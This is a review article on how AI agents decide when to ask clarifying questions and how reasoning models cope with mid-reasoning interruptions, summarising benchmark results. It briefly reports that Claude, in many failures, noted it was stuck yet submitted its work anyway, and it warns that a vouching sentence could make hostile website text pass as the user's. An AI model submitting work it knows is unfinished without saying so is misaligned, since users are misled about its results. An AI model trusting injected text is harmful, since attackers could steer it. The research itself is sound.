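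The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives had been tuned to each task. Both exceptions came at the highest cost per question. With Gemini on the guessing tasks, the method scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a cost of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method could not do worse on average than never asking, so Gemini must have overestimated the value of the answers. Such overestimates hurt the method most when the cost per question is high.

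Somebody still has to specify how burdensome a question is and how valuable each outcome is, although Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free. They also gave the agent a preset list of questions, each with a few possible answers. The writer's agent would have to come up with both itself.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers that the user may correct the agent after it acts. If the writer will check the totals anyway and can fix them with one message, asking beforehand gains little. In simulated household tasks, the paper's method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Both used Llama 3.1 70B.

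When simulated users could correct answers, only one of the methods tested reduced the total number of questions and corrections. But the simulated users had a description of what they wanted and could compare each answer with it. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people accepted nearly half of an agent's wrong answers. An agent that relies on people to correct its answers should allow for the errors they miss.

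### Missed questions and needless ones

These methods start from a question that the agent has already thought of. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI tested whether agents notice what is missing. They took 300 programming and database tasks that models could already solve and put three to five gaps in each. For example, one task is to count the "quick" pit stops in a set of races, but "quick" is not defined. Other gaps are ambiguous or contradictory instructions. Agents usually find the gaps only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had no access to it.

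The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who gave the missing fact if the question concerned one of the gaps and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant. In each cell below, the first figure is for database tasks and the second for programming:

| Model | Gaps missed | Questions that were needless | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 77% | 45% / 44% | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% |
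| GPT-5.4 | 77% / 73% | 46% / 48% | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% / 64% | 64% / 53% | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% / 65% | 46% / 74% | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% |

"Solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column is so low partly because the agent has to fill every gap to succeed. An agent that finds each of four gaps 80% of the time will find all four in about 41% of its attempts.

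The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in their knowledge, while Claude more often noticed the gap. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better estimates of uncertainty would not fix that, because the agent already had enough information to decide to ask.

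Trinh and colleagues combine both kinds of error in a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps found and the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, scores about 15%. This stops an agent from doing well by asking about everything, but the score doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Missing a gap could lose the writer an hour, while a needless question takes eight minutes of her time. Because the researchers designed the tasks to fail if any gap was left unfilled, their test measures whether agents notice gaps, not whether they can tell which ones are worth a question.

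Current models solve many more of these tasks. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0, while GPT-5.4 had 9.7. The page doesn't label the score, but it is probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. If so, the leaders now do about as well when they have to ask for missing facts as the spring models did when they were given every fact. The ranking doesn't show how many needless questions the models ask. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some developers may have trained their models on them.

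For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted information from working tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on them. Agents reliably succeeded on 70 versions despite the missing information, so a question would have been unnecessary. On the other 215, they always failed or had mixed results.

On tasks that involved choosing among many software tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points, though Sonnet asked less than half as many questions. On programming tasks, Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A model's habits on one kind of work therefore don't reliably predict its behavior on another. All five models tested have since been superseded.

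Other tests of newer models suggest they still often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds phrased web tasks in their own words. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions, about one for every five runs. Only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the performance it lost when users rephrased the task. In most cases where models lost points, they had tried to do what the user asked and got it wrong, which a question about missing requirements would not have prevented.

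Zhou comes closest to testing the rule. A solver identified which missing facts would change the best plan, and the tasks also included similar-sounding facts that wouldn't change it. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. If the models had chosen questions by their value, the gap between those rates should have been much larger.

### Prompting, training or a separate module

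Prompting is the easiest way to change how often an agent asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. Across 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Being able to ask raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. That is about 0.13 points for each question to the busy user and about 0.06 for each of the 142 extra questions to the waiting user. Sonnet seems to have dropped mainly its less valuable questions when the user was busy, which fits the rule.

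A prompt can also have the agent rate how much the request leaves open separately from its confidence in its next action, as in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). The sales agent could be certain that it had added up the months correctly and still not know which months the writer meant.

Having a model reason for longer is less promising. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to its own interpretation of the request.

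Training can make an agent better at noticing gaps. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its performance on database tasks, so the model had learned something general about when to ask.

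But this kind of reward teaches the model a fixed threshold for asking. Leaving aside the final reward, a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, however much harm the gap would do. A question about the colour of the writer's charts would earn the same reward as one about her quarters.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by training on results. They run the agent several times from the same point in a task, with and without a particular question, and use the difference in results as the question's value. A separate controller learns to predict that value and asks only if the prediction is positive, while the agent learns to make better use of the answers. With the small model Qwen3-4B, this method had the best average score in all ten settings tested. Even without the controller, the trained agent did better than it had before training. The method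 needs tasks that researchers can replay many times with a simulated user, which would be hard to arrange for a six-hour job.

A separate module can be much simpler. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a second model that reads the conversation and replies either "NO" or "YES" with one short question. Its instructions rule out questions that the agent could answer with its own tools. A module like this can be added to an existing agent, and one that calculates values, like Dong's, can use a new penalty for each question without retraining. However, a separate module requires extra computation at every decision, and it will make poor decisions if it relies on a model's poor estimates.

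Training looks like the best way to get agents to notice gaps, since neither stating the burden of an interruption nor calculating whether to ask helps with a question that nobody has thought of. That burden changes during the day, so it should be specified separately rather than trained into the model. With a single agent, the writer could put it in her request: "A question takes me about eight minutes, and redoing the charts would take an hour." With several agents, she needs a module that receives all their questions, because no single agent has access to everything else waiting for her.

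## How early in a task should an agent ask?

An agent should usually quickly check any files that might answer its question, then ask before doing work that depends on the answer. In the most direct test of timing, telling agents the missing goal of a short task after their first action or two nearly doubled their success rate, while telling them late made no difference. On programming tasks, however, answers helped even near the end. Newer agents have done better when they asked all their questions before writing any code.

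### Four kinds of missing information

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran that test on tasks from LHAW, the collection that Pu and colleagues made by deleting information from working tasks. The deleted information is of four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example from the sales analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or in what form | Whether the writer wants charts, a table or both |
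| Input | Where to find the data | Which of two sales files is current |
| Constraint | A rule or limit on the work | Count only sales in shops |
| Context | Background that the request takes for granted | The company's financial year starts in February |

Questions can be hard to classify. Gulati and colleagues treat a time period, such as the last month of 2022, as a constraint. By that standard, "first quarter means February to April" is also a constraint, but the fact that would establish this meaning is context. An agent that timed its questions by kind would have to classify each one first, and it could reasonably classify this one as a question about either a constraint or context.

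### Why an answer loses value

An answer is worth less once the agent has acted on a guess. Gulati and colleagues express this as a bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of getting the answer at time t, and V(0) is its value at the start. C(t) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing fact.

Suppose the sales analysis takes 20 actions. The agent spends eight on cleaning the data, which doesn't depend on the meaning of "quarter", and 12 on totals and charts, which do. With a 20% chance of a mistake that loses the writer 60 minutes, an answer at the start is worth 12 minutes to her. The bound then gives these values:

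| Actions so far | Actions that depend on the quarters | Commitment | Most the answer can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0% | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 9.6 minutes |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 8 minutes |
| 16 | 8 | 50% | 6 minutes |

A question that takes eight minutes of the user's time is not worth asking after the agent's 12th action, but the agent loses nothing by waiting until the ninth.

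The formula is more useful as a rough guide than as a strict limit. It assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, but an agent that has summed one quarter over the wrong months can sum it again in seconds. It also measures dependent actions as a share of the actions so far, not of the whole task. If the agent's first action depended on the quarters, commitment would be 100% and the formula would give the answer no value, even with 19 actions still to go. At the end of the 20 actions, commitment would be only 60%.

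Gulati and colleagues used the idea of commitment, which they did not measure, to predict that answers about goals and context would lose their value quickly, because these affect nearly everything the agent does afterwards. They expected answers about inputs to lose value more slowly, because an agent can find some inputs by exploring. They thought a constraint given late might even disrupt work that had already violated it.

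### Supplying the answer at a fixed point

The experiment used 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas supplied 36 short tasks that require software tools, TheAgentCompany 30 office tasks in a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro 18 repairs to real code. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all 84 tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on those from MCP-Atlas.

Each model tried each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition, the model had full instructions. In the other six, the instructions left out a fact. The model never learned it in one of these, and in the other five a simulated user supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, with a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

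The agents could not ask questions, so the results show how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not an agent would have noticed that it needed one. The message is closer in form to an unprompted correction from the person than to a reply.

The message's timing is a percentage of the average number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. MCP-Atlas tasks need only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% message comes after the first action, or after the second in the longest tasks. In the shortest tasks, the 30% message also comes after the first action.

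These are the shares of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one task tried by one model:

| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | No answer | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
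| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 5 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| TheAgentCompany, constraint | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
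| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 75% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% |

### Do goals really go stale faster than inputs?

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal that came after the first action or two helped almost as much as full instructions. Most of the benefit was gone if the answer came 30% of the way through the task, and all of it was gone by 70%. In one task, the user wanted the data as CSV, for use in a spreadsheet, but the models assumed JSON. When the answer came at 10%, they produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

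Success fell more gradually when the missing fact was an input than when it was a goal. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about an input keeps its value until about halfway through the task, while an answer about a goal loses nearly all of its value after the first 10%.

Answers about the goal and answers about inputs both lost about three quarters of their benefit between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. At 10%, an answer about the goal raised success by 38 percentage points over no answer, and at 30% by only 10. For inputs, the gain fell from 13 points to 3, and those 3 points amount to about one case in 28. Answers about inputs clearly helped less to begin with. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and try them, so it needs the user's answer less.

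The SWE-Bench Pro results also don't show answers about goals losing value faster than answers about inputs. An answer about the goal 90% of the way through a task still had over 60% of the benefit it had at 10%, compared with about a third for inputs. Gulati and colleagues advise confirming goals within the first few actions and asking about inputs within the first half of the task. That is sensible for short tasks like those in MCP-Atlas, but the evidence for treating the two differently elsewhere is weak.

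### Is a late answer worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that deferring any kind of clarification past the midpoint of a task makes performance worse than never asking, but their own results contradict this. Their table contains 22 success rates for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through the task. Twelve are higher than the rate with no answer, six are lower and four are the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, every late answer led to a higher success rate than no answer.

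Where late answers did worse than no answer, the differences were small or the samples tiny. The largest shortfall, for context on MCP-Atlas at 70%, comes from one case out of five. The next largest, for inputs at 90%, comes from about two cases out of 28. The researchers tested only whether answers improved on no answer, not whether late answers did harm.

A late answer can still do harm in an individual task. In one, agents writing a budget report were told halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands. Some made rounding or formatting errors while converting their figures, and scored lower than agents that were never told the rule.

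SWE-Bench Pro may in turn make late answers look better than they are. A model given full instructions finished some of its tasks in only one action. In those tasks, the answer comes after the first action in all five conditions, so an answer labelled "90%" isn't late. Including these tasks flattens the curves. The data are also noisy enough that, in the context results, agents did worse with full instructions than with no answer.

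Results on TheAgentCompany reveal little about timing because the models failed most of its tasks even with full instructions. When the goal was missing, they did no better with an answer at any point than without one. The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. The researchers say they assigned each case to only one kind of missing information, so thirty tasks and three models can make at most 90 cases, but the counts for this benchmark total 130.

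The researchers also looked for the latest point at which an answer still reliably helped. They found one, at 30%, only for missing goals and constraints in tasks that agents could not complete without the missing fact. No point passed the test in the other groups, but with so few cases, this doesn't mean that answers were useless.

To see whether the effect of timing depends on the task or the model, Gulati and colleagues compared how the models ranked across tasks and timings. The rank correlations were high on TheAgentCompany (0.78 to 0.87) and lower across all three benchmarks (0.34 to 0.67). They infer that timing effects depend mostly on the task. But the models' results would also correlate if they all failed the same hard tasks regardless of when the answer came, which is likely on a benchmark where they failed most of the time.

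The evidence that delay wastes work is more consistent. The researchers counted the actions agents took before getting an answer that did not appear in runs with full instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, these rose from 0.7 actions when the answer came 10% of the way through to 10.4 when it came at 90%. As a share of all actions before the answer, they rose from 0% to 22% on TheAgentCompany and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. These are upper estimates of wasted work, because an agent can learn something useful from an action it would not have needed with full instructions. Even so, an agent that succeeds after a late answer will often have taken longer.

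### When models choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the models could ask for themselves. The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and instructed the models to ask the user for it:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average position of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
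| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None | Not stated |

When Claude asked, it asked exactly one question, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7. Claude succeeded more often. The researchers suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, but say the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

According to the abstract, no model asked within the best window. That is true for goals if the window ends at 10%, but questions at 43% and 50% fall within the paper's own window for inputs. On TheAgentCompany, forced answers about goals didn't help at any point, so these sessions aren't evidence that the models would have succeeded by asking sooner. The percentages can also mislead, because a question that was the first of only two actions would count as 50%.

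These models date from late 2025. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 models, on 48 tasks. The agents asked a question in 32% of runs with a missing goal, 16% of runs with missing context (which in this test includes inputs), and only 5% of runs with a missing constraint, such as a rule against opening certain files. They finished 78% of the tasks with a missing constraint, and every finished run broke a rule they hadn't been told about.

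Huang and colleagues did not measure how far into a run the questions came. Their results still matter for timing, because an agent can't ask early about a limit it hasn't noticed. If the writer doesn't want the agent to touch last year's figures, she should say so in her request rather than rely on the agent to ask.

### Questions before code, or during it

The newest test of timing comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The initial request leaves out important requirements, and a simulated client answers the agent's questions. In one version, the agent had to finish asking before it started to code. In another, it could alternate between the two. These are the shares of tasks in which the finished software passed every check:

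| Model | No questions | Questions and code mixed | All questions before code | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking first roughly doubled Luna's success rate and tripled Flash's. Li and colleagues suggest that agents in the mixed version mistook assumptions they had dropped for current requirements. Both models also scored lower in that version on a separate test of how well they understood what the client wanted, Luna by 13 points and Flash by 22.

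A simpler explanation is that an agent free to start coding may ask fewer or worse questions, and so learn less. Gulati's group supplied the same fact at different times, but here the agents chose their own questions, so the study compares two ways of working rather than early and late answers. The comparison also covers only two inexpensive models. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks when it asked first, the best result of the nine models tested, but the researchers did not try it in the mixed version.

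Even when agents had to ask their questions first, they typically stopped with complete information on only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The real clients and freelancers also left some requirements until later. In their conversations, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages, and the other 31% came up after that. A rule that forbids questions after the work begins would miss those later requirements.

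### Ask at once or look first?

The user is easiest to reach just after sending a request, but the agent then knows least about what it needs. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 noticed far fewer gaps in database tasks when it could not open the database. The drop was smallest for contradictory instructions, because the conflict is often visible in the request. An agent can ask about a contradiction immediately, but it may have to open a sales table to find out that "quarter" is ambiguous.

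An agent that looks first may also find the answer itself, for instance in last year's report. OpenAI's *Best practices* describes a Plan mode in Codex that lets the agent gather context, ask clarifying questions and make a plan before it implements anything. In *plan prompt (#9975)*, a version of the model's instructions for this mode, the order is "explore first, ask second". The model should ask only about things it can't work out from the files, and it must not edit any files while it plans.

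An agent can largely avoid the conflict between asking early and exploring by reading files without editing them. It hasn't yet built anything on a guess, so the answer should be about as useful as it was at the start. In the questions-first version of SWE-Clar, agents could inspect the client's files before and between questions but could not start building.

Exploring before asking also has risks. Trinh and colleagues found that confusing databases led agents to settle on the wrong table or definition, after which the agents no longer saw a reason to ask. A long search can also outlast the time when the person who wrote the task is free to answer.

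Whether an agent should search further before asking depends partly on what else it has to do. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work left can be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In one of their examples, the person is available half the time and there is a 50% chance that old records contain the answer. Notifying the person costs one unit, as do getting an answer and each period of delay, and a search costs 0.1. If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first has an expected cost of 3.1 units, against 3.3 for asking at once. With one period of other work, asking at once has a slightly lower expected cost, at 3.55 units against 3.60 for searching first.

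For the sales agent, this means checking the files briefly, asking about the quarters right away if the files don't settle the question, and cleaning the data while it waits. If it notices the problem only after the cleaning, when it can't go any further, it has more reason to search last year's reports before interrupting her.

The agent should ask before it starts the work that depends on the answer. Huang and colleagues also recommend this, but they did not test it. A fixed percentage is a poor substitute on long jobs. The 10% figure comes from MCP-Atlas tasks, which end within 20 actions. Ten percent of a six-hour analysis is 36 minutes, and by then the agent might have only cleaned data, or it might have already sent wrong totals to the finance department.

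Some questions will come up late even if the agent prepares carefully. Halfway through the charts, it may discover that the company records returned goods in a separate file, and it won't know whether to subtract them. It should stop work on the affected totals and ask, if redoing them would take less of the writer's time than a mistake would. Even if it has already drawn every chart, her answer will be nearly as useful as it would have been that morning if a program can redraw them in a minute.

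## What happens when a person cuts into a model's reasoning?

A message that arrives while a model is reasoning can cause it to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. In the main study of this problem, accuracy fell by up to 60% when researchers changed a question late in the reasoning. Adding a short prompt fixed this on easier mathematics, but only partly on contest problems and programming. Some commercial products hold such messages until the model reaches a stopping point, so the worst results may not apply to them.

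Current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. They try an approach, check it and correct it, sometimes for minutes. A model produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If a person sends a message partway through, the model continues from a half-finished argument about the old request.

Suppose the sales agent is working out how to treat returned goods when the writer tells it to count only sales in shops. It hasn't calculated anything yet, so there are no wrong totals to correct. But it has already produced two minutes of reasoning that assumes online orders count.

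### Three kinds of interruption

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, mainly tested three models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the researchers could edit the reasoning directly. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (which is easy), MATH-500 and AIME (a hard contest for school students), and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench.

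Each model first solved each problem undisturbed. The researchers then cut its reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted a message and let the model continue:

| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | A marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes with the opening of an answer to fill in | The model goes on reasoning inside its answer |
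| Hurry up | A request to finish quickly | The model drops its reasoning almost at once |
| The problem has changed | A correction to the question | The model doubts the correction and keeps working on the old question |

### "Answer now"

When the researchers forced an answer, accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning the model had completed, so even unfinished reasoning was useful. On AIME, stopping early did the most harm on problems that needed a moderate amount of reasoning. The three models lost almost nothing on problems they normally solved with little reasoning, and they usually failed the problems that needed the most, even when allowed to continue.

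Early stops on hard problems also produced answers up to ten times longer than usual, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. In one programming problem, the model had to work out which roads lie on every shortest route between two towns. It started writing the program, then filled it with comments (lines the computer ignores) such as "I'm stuck" and "Not sure. Let's think again." Requiring the answer to start as program code had little effect because the model could still reason in the comments.

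On mathematics problems, requiring a fixed format made responses shorter but less accurate. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to fill in Caroline's age before it had finished thinking. It wrote 12, then wrote an explanation that gave 24.

Leakage lengthens answers but doesn't directly cause errors, so the paper doesn't attribute a share of the errors to it. The answer is normally much shorter than the reasoning, so even a very long answer may arrive sooner than if the model had finished thinking. But someone who asks for an immediate answer may wait longer than they expect.

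### "Hurry up"

Qwen and GPT-OSS wrote less when told to hurry, while Magistral changed little. Accuracy held up on the easier mathematics but fell by up to 30% on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this to what they call panic, which they define as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space for text. The name describes a pattern in the output, not a feeling. GPT-OSS-20B did this in the following shares of runs:

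| Reasoning completed when told to hurry | AIME | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

In one AIME problem, the model had to find the chance that a lottery player won the grand prize, given that she won something. It had correctly counted 115 winning draws and was checking the count when the request to hurry arrived. It stopped checking and wrote its answer, but in the last division it put 1/105 instead of 1/115.

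When the request comes 30% of the way through, the paper attributes over 90% of the new errors to panic. Elsewhere, it attributes up to 80% of the performance loss to panic. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the smaller 20B version, in 52.8% of runs compared with 30.7%.

The wording of the request may have contributed. The researchers inserted it in the model's own voice, including the promise "I will complete my reasoning promptly". A model continuing from that sentence might well stop sooner than one reading a user's request to be quick.

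Asking a model to hurry can also backfire near the end of its reasoning. When the request came 90% of the way through, some models wrote more than they would have without the request, because they used extra tokens to respond to it.

### "The problem has changed"

To test corrections, Wu and colleagues altered each problem and then used the update to change it back. In one altered problem, a triangle has two sides of 10 units, the third side is a prime number, and the model has to find the smallest perimeter. The update changes the two equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and asks for the largest perimeter. A model that ignores the update will almost certainly get the wrong answer.

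Accuracy often fell substantially, especially after late updates. The researchers attribute this to a pattern they call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and carries on with the old problem. In one programming task, a jury awarded scores from 0 to *y*, and the update changed the minimum to 1. The model went back and forth between the two versions in its reasoning, although it had been told to expect updates.

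A GPT-5 classifier classified about 80% of the errors models made after an update 30% of the way through their reasoning as involving self-doubt. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a small sample. The classifier examined only failures, so we can't tell how often models expressed doubt and still succeeded, or how many of the errors the doubt caused.

Models normally express some doubt when text is inserted into their reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models express more doubt immediately after researchers alter their reasoning, then return to their usual level within about five sentences. The increase is smallest after harmless changes. This doubt is useful when the inserted text is wrong, but a problem if it leads the model to reject a genuine correction.

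A model can also accept a correction and then fail to use it. In one example from *EchoChain* (2026), a test of voice assistants, an assistant acknowledges a user's caffeine limit and then recommends a caffeinated drink. Other assistants forget earlier requirements after an interruption, or respond to the interruption and never finish the original request. If the sales agent replies "Understood, shops only", the writer still has to check that the totals exclude online orders.

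The updates in the mathematics tests were larger than most corrections people make. The researchers had GPT-5 change at least four details of each problem when possible, while the writer's correction changes one. A smaller correction might do less damage.

Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) also found in *Asynchronous Reasoning* that early information works better. Their method lets existing models think, write and receive input at the same time without further training. They withheld part of each mathematics problem, then added it to both the question and the reasoning. Accuracy was close to that on the full problem when the missing part arrived early, but fell when it arrived later. Web tasks can show the opposite pattern. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, large models did best when the interruption came late, while smaller models did worse.

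### How far a short prompt helps

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the model's self-doubt by adding a few sentences around the update, again in the model's own voice. The most important was "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." The next was an instruction to revise the model's reasoning.

Adding text that vouches for the update and tells the model to use it removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500. On AIME and LiveCodeBench it only reduced the loss, and Qwen remained especially unreliable on programming. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter. Because the added text does both things at once, it's unclear from this test which part helps.

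The model hasn't verified who sent the message, so it might also accept hostile text from a website if the same sentence were attached. A product should therefore add the sentence only when its own software has confirmed that the message came from the user.

Shortening the reasoning did not solve the problem. With Chain of Draft, a method that has the model write shorter notes, Qwen3-8B still produced programming answers 6.27 times their usual length when stopped 30% of the way through its reasoning. It also panicked more often on AIME when told to hurry, in 13.1% of runs rather than 3.8%.

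### What commercial products do with the message

A person using a commercial agent usually can't insert text into its reasoning. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a feature of the GPT-6 models that accepts messages while a response is running. The server queues the message, lets the model finish the item it is producing, and then starts a new response that includes the message. An acknowledgement means only that the message is in the queue. GitHub's *steering and queueing* describes a similar arrangement for Copilot agents, in which the software adds the message before the next request to the model.

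Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by ending the reasoning and sending the update as a new user message. Models did slightly worse than with the added sentences, but better than when the update appeared mid-reasoning without explanation. The loss of up to 60% is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in products that deliver messages this way.

Waiting for a better moment to interrupt may also matter less for a model than for a person. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B finish its paragraph before stopping it or changing a mathematics problem, the pattern of results did not change. People often resume faster if they can finish a step first, but a model's unfinished sentence remains in its context.

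The experiments by Wu's group do not show how well the GPT-6 models handle a queued message. The researchers could not edit a closed model's reasoning, so they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts as part of its answer. The model showed all three failures, but it was much weaker in this form than usual. The tests also used single questions, not long tasks with tools.

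### Training models for interruptions

Developers can train models to answer even when their reasoning is stopped early. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, set separate length limits for the reasoning and the answer, and train the model on reasoning that ends early. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) varies the limit during training and rewards correct answers at several points. Both methods prepare a model for a user who wants an answer immediately, but not for one who changes the problem.

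In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues trained a small model on two video games that keep moving while it thinks. New positions entered its reasoning as they occurred, and the game gradually sped up during training. The model won 69% of games at the highest speed in a version of Frogger it had not practised, where a frog has to cross a road and return. A model that had to act within a fixed amount of reasoning won 24%, and one trained on a game that waited for it won none.

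Seeing new positions while reasoning helped the model most when it had time to use them. In Snake, the other game, this raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 out of 1 at a moderate speed, but only from 0.54 to 0.57 at twice that speed. The training might also help with a person's corrections, but the researchers didn't test that. A model also has to decide whether to believe a person's correction, which it doesn't have to do with a car's new position.

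*Interaction Models*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a model the company built to take input continuously. The model alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and producing 200 milliseconds of output. A second model does longer reasoning in the background, and the first model adds the results to the conversation. A person can therefore speak at any time, but the background model still needs to receive any correction and revise its work.

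### Finish, insert or restart?

If the writer only wants an answer sooner, she should usually let the model finish. She can rarely tell how close it is to the end, and a rushed answer to a hard question is more likely to be wrong. Stopping it makes sense when a rough answer now is more useful than a better one later. She can also let it finish if her change affects only the last step, such as the colour of a chart.

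If a fact changes while the model is reasoning, the person can either insert a correction or restart with a corrected request. Inserting a correction usually takes less computation. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, the total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the normal amount, even after a late update, and accuracy was about the same regardless of when the update came. Restarting after 90% of the normal reasoning brings the total to 190%.

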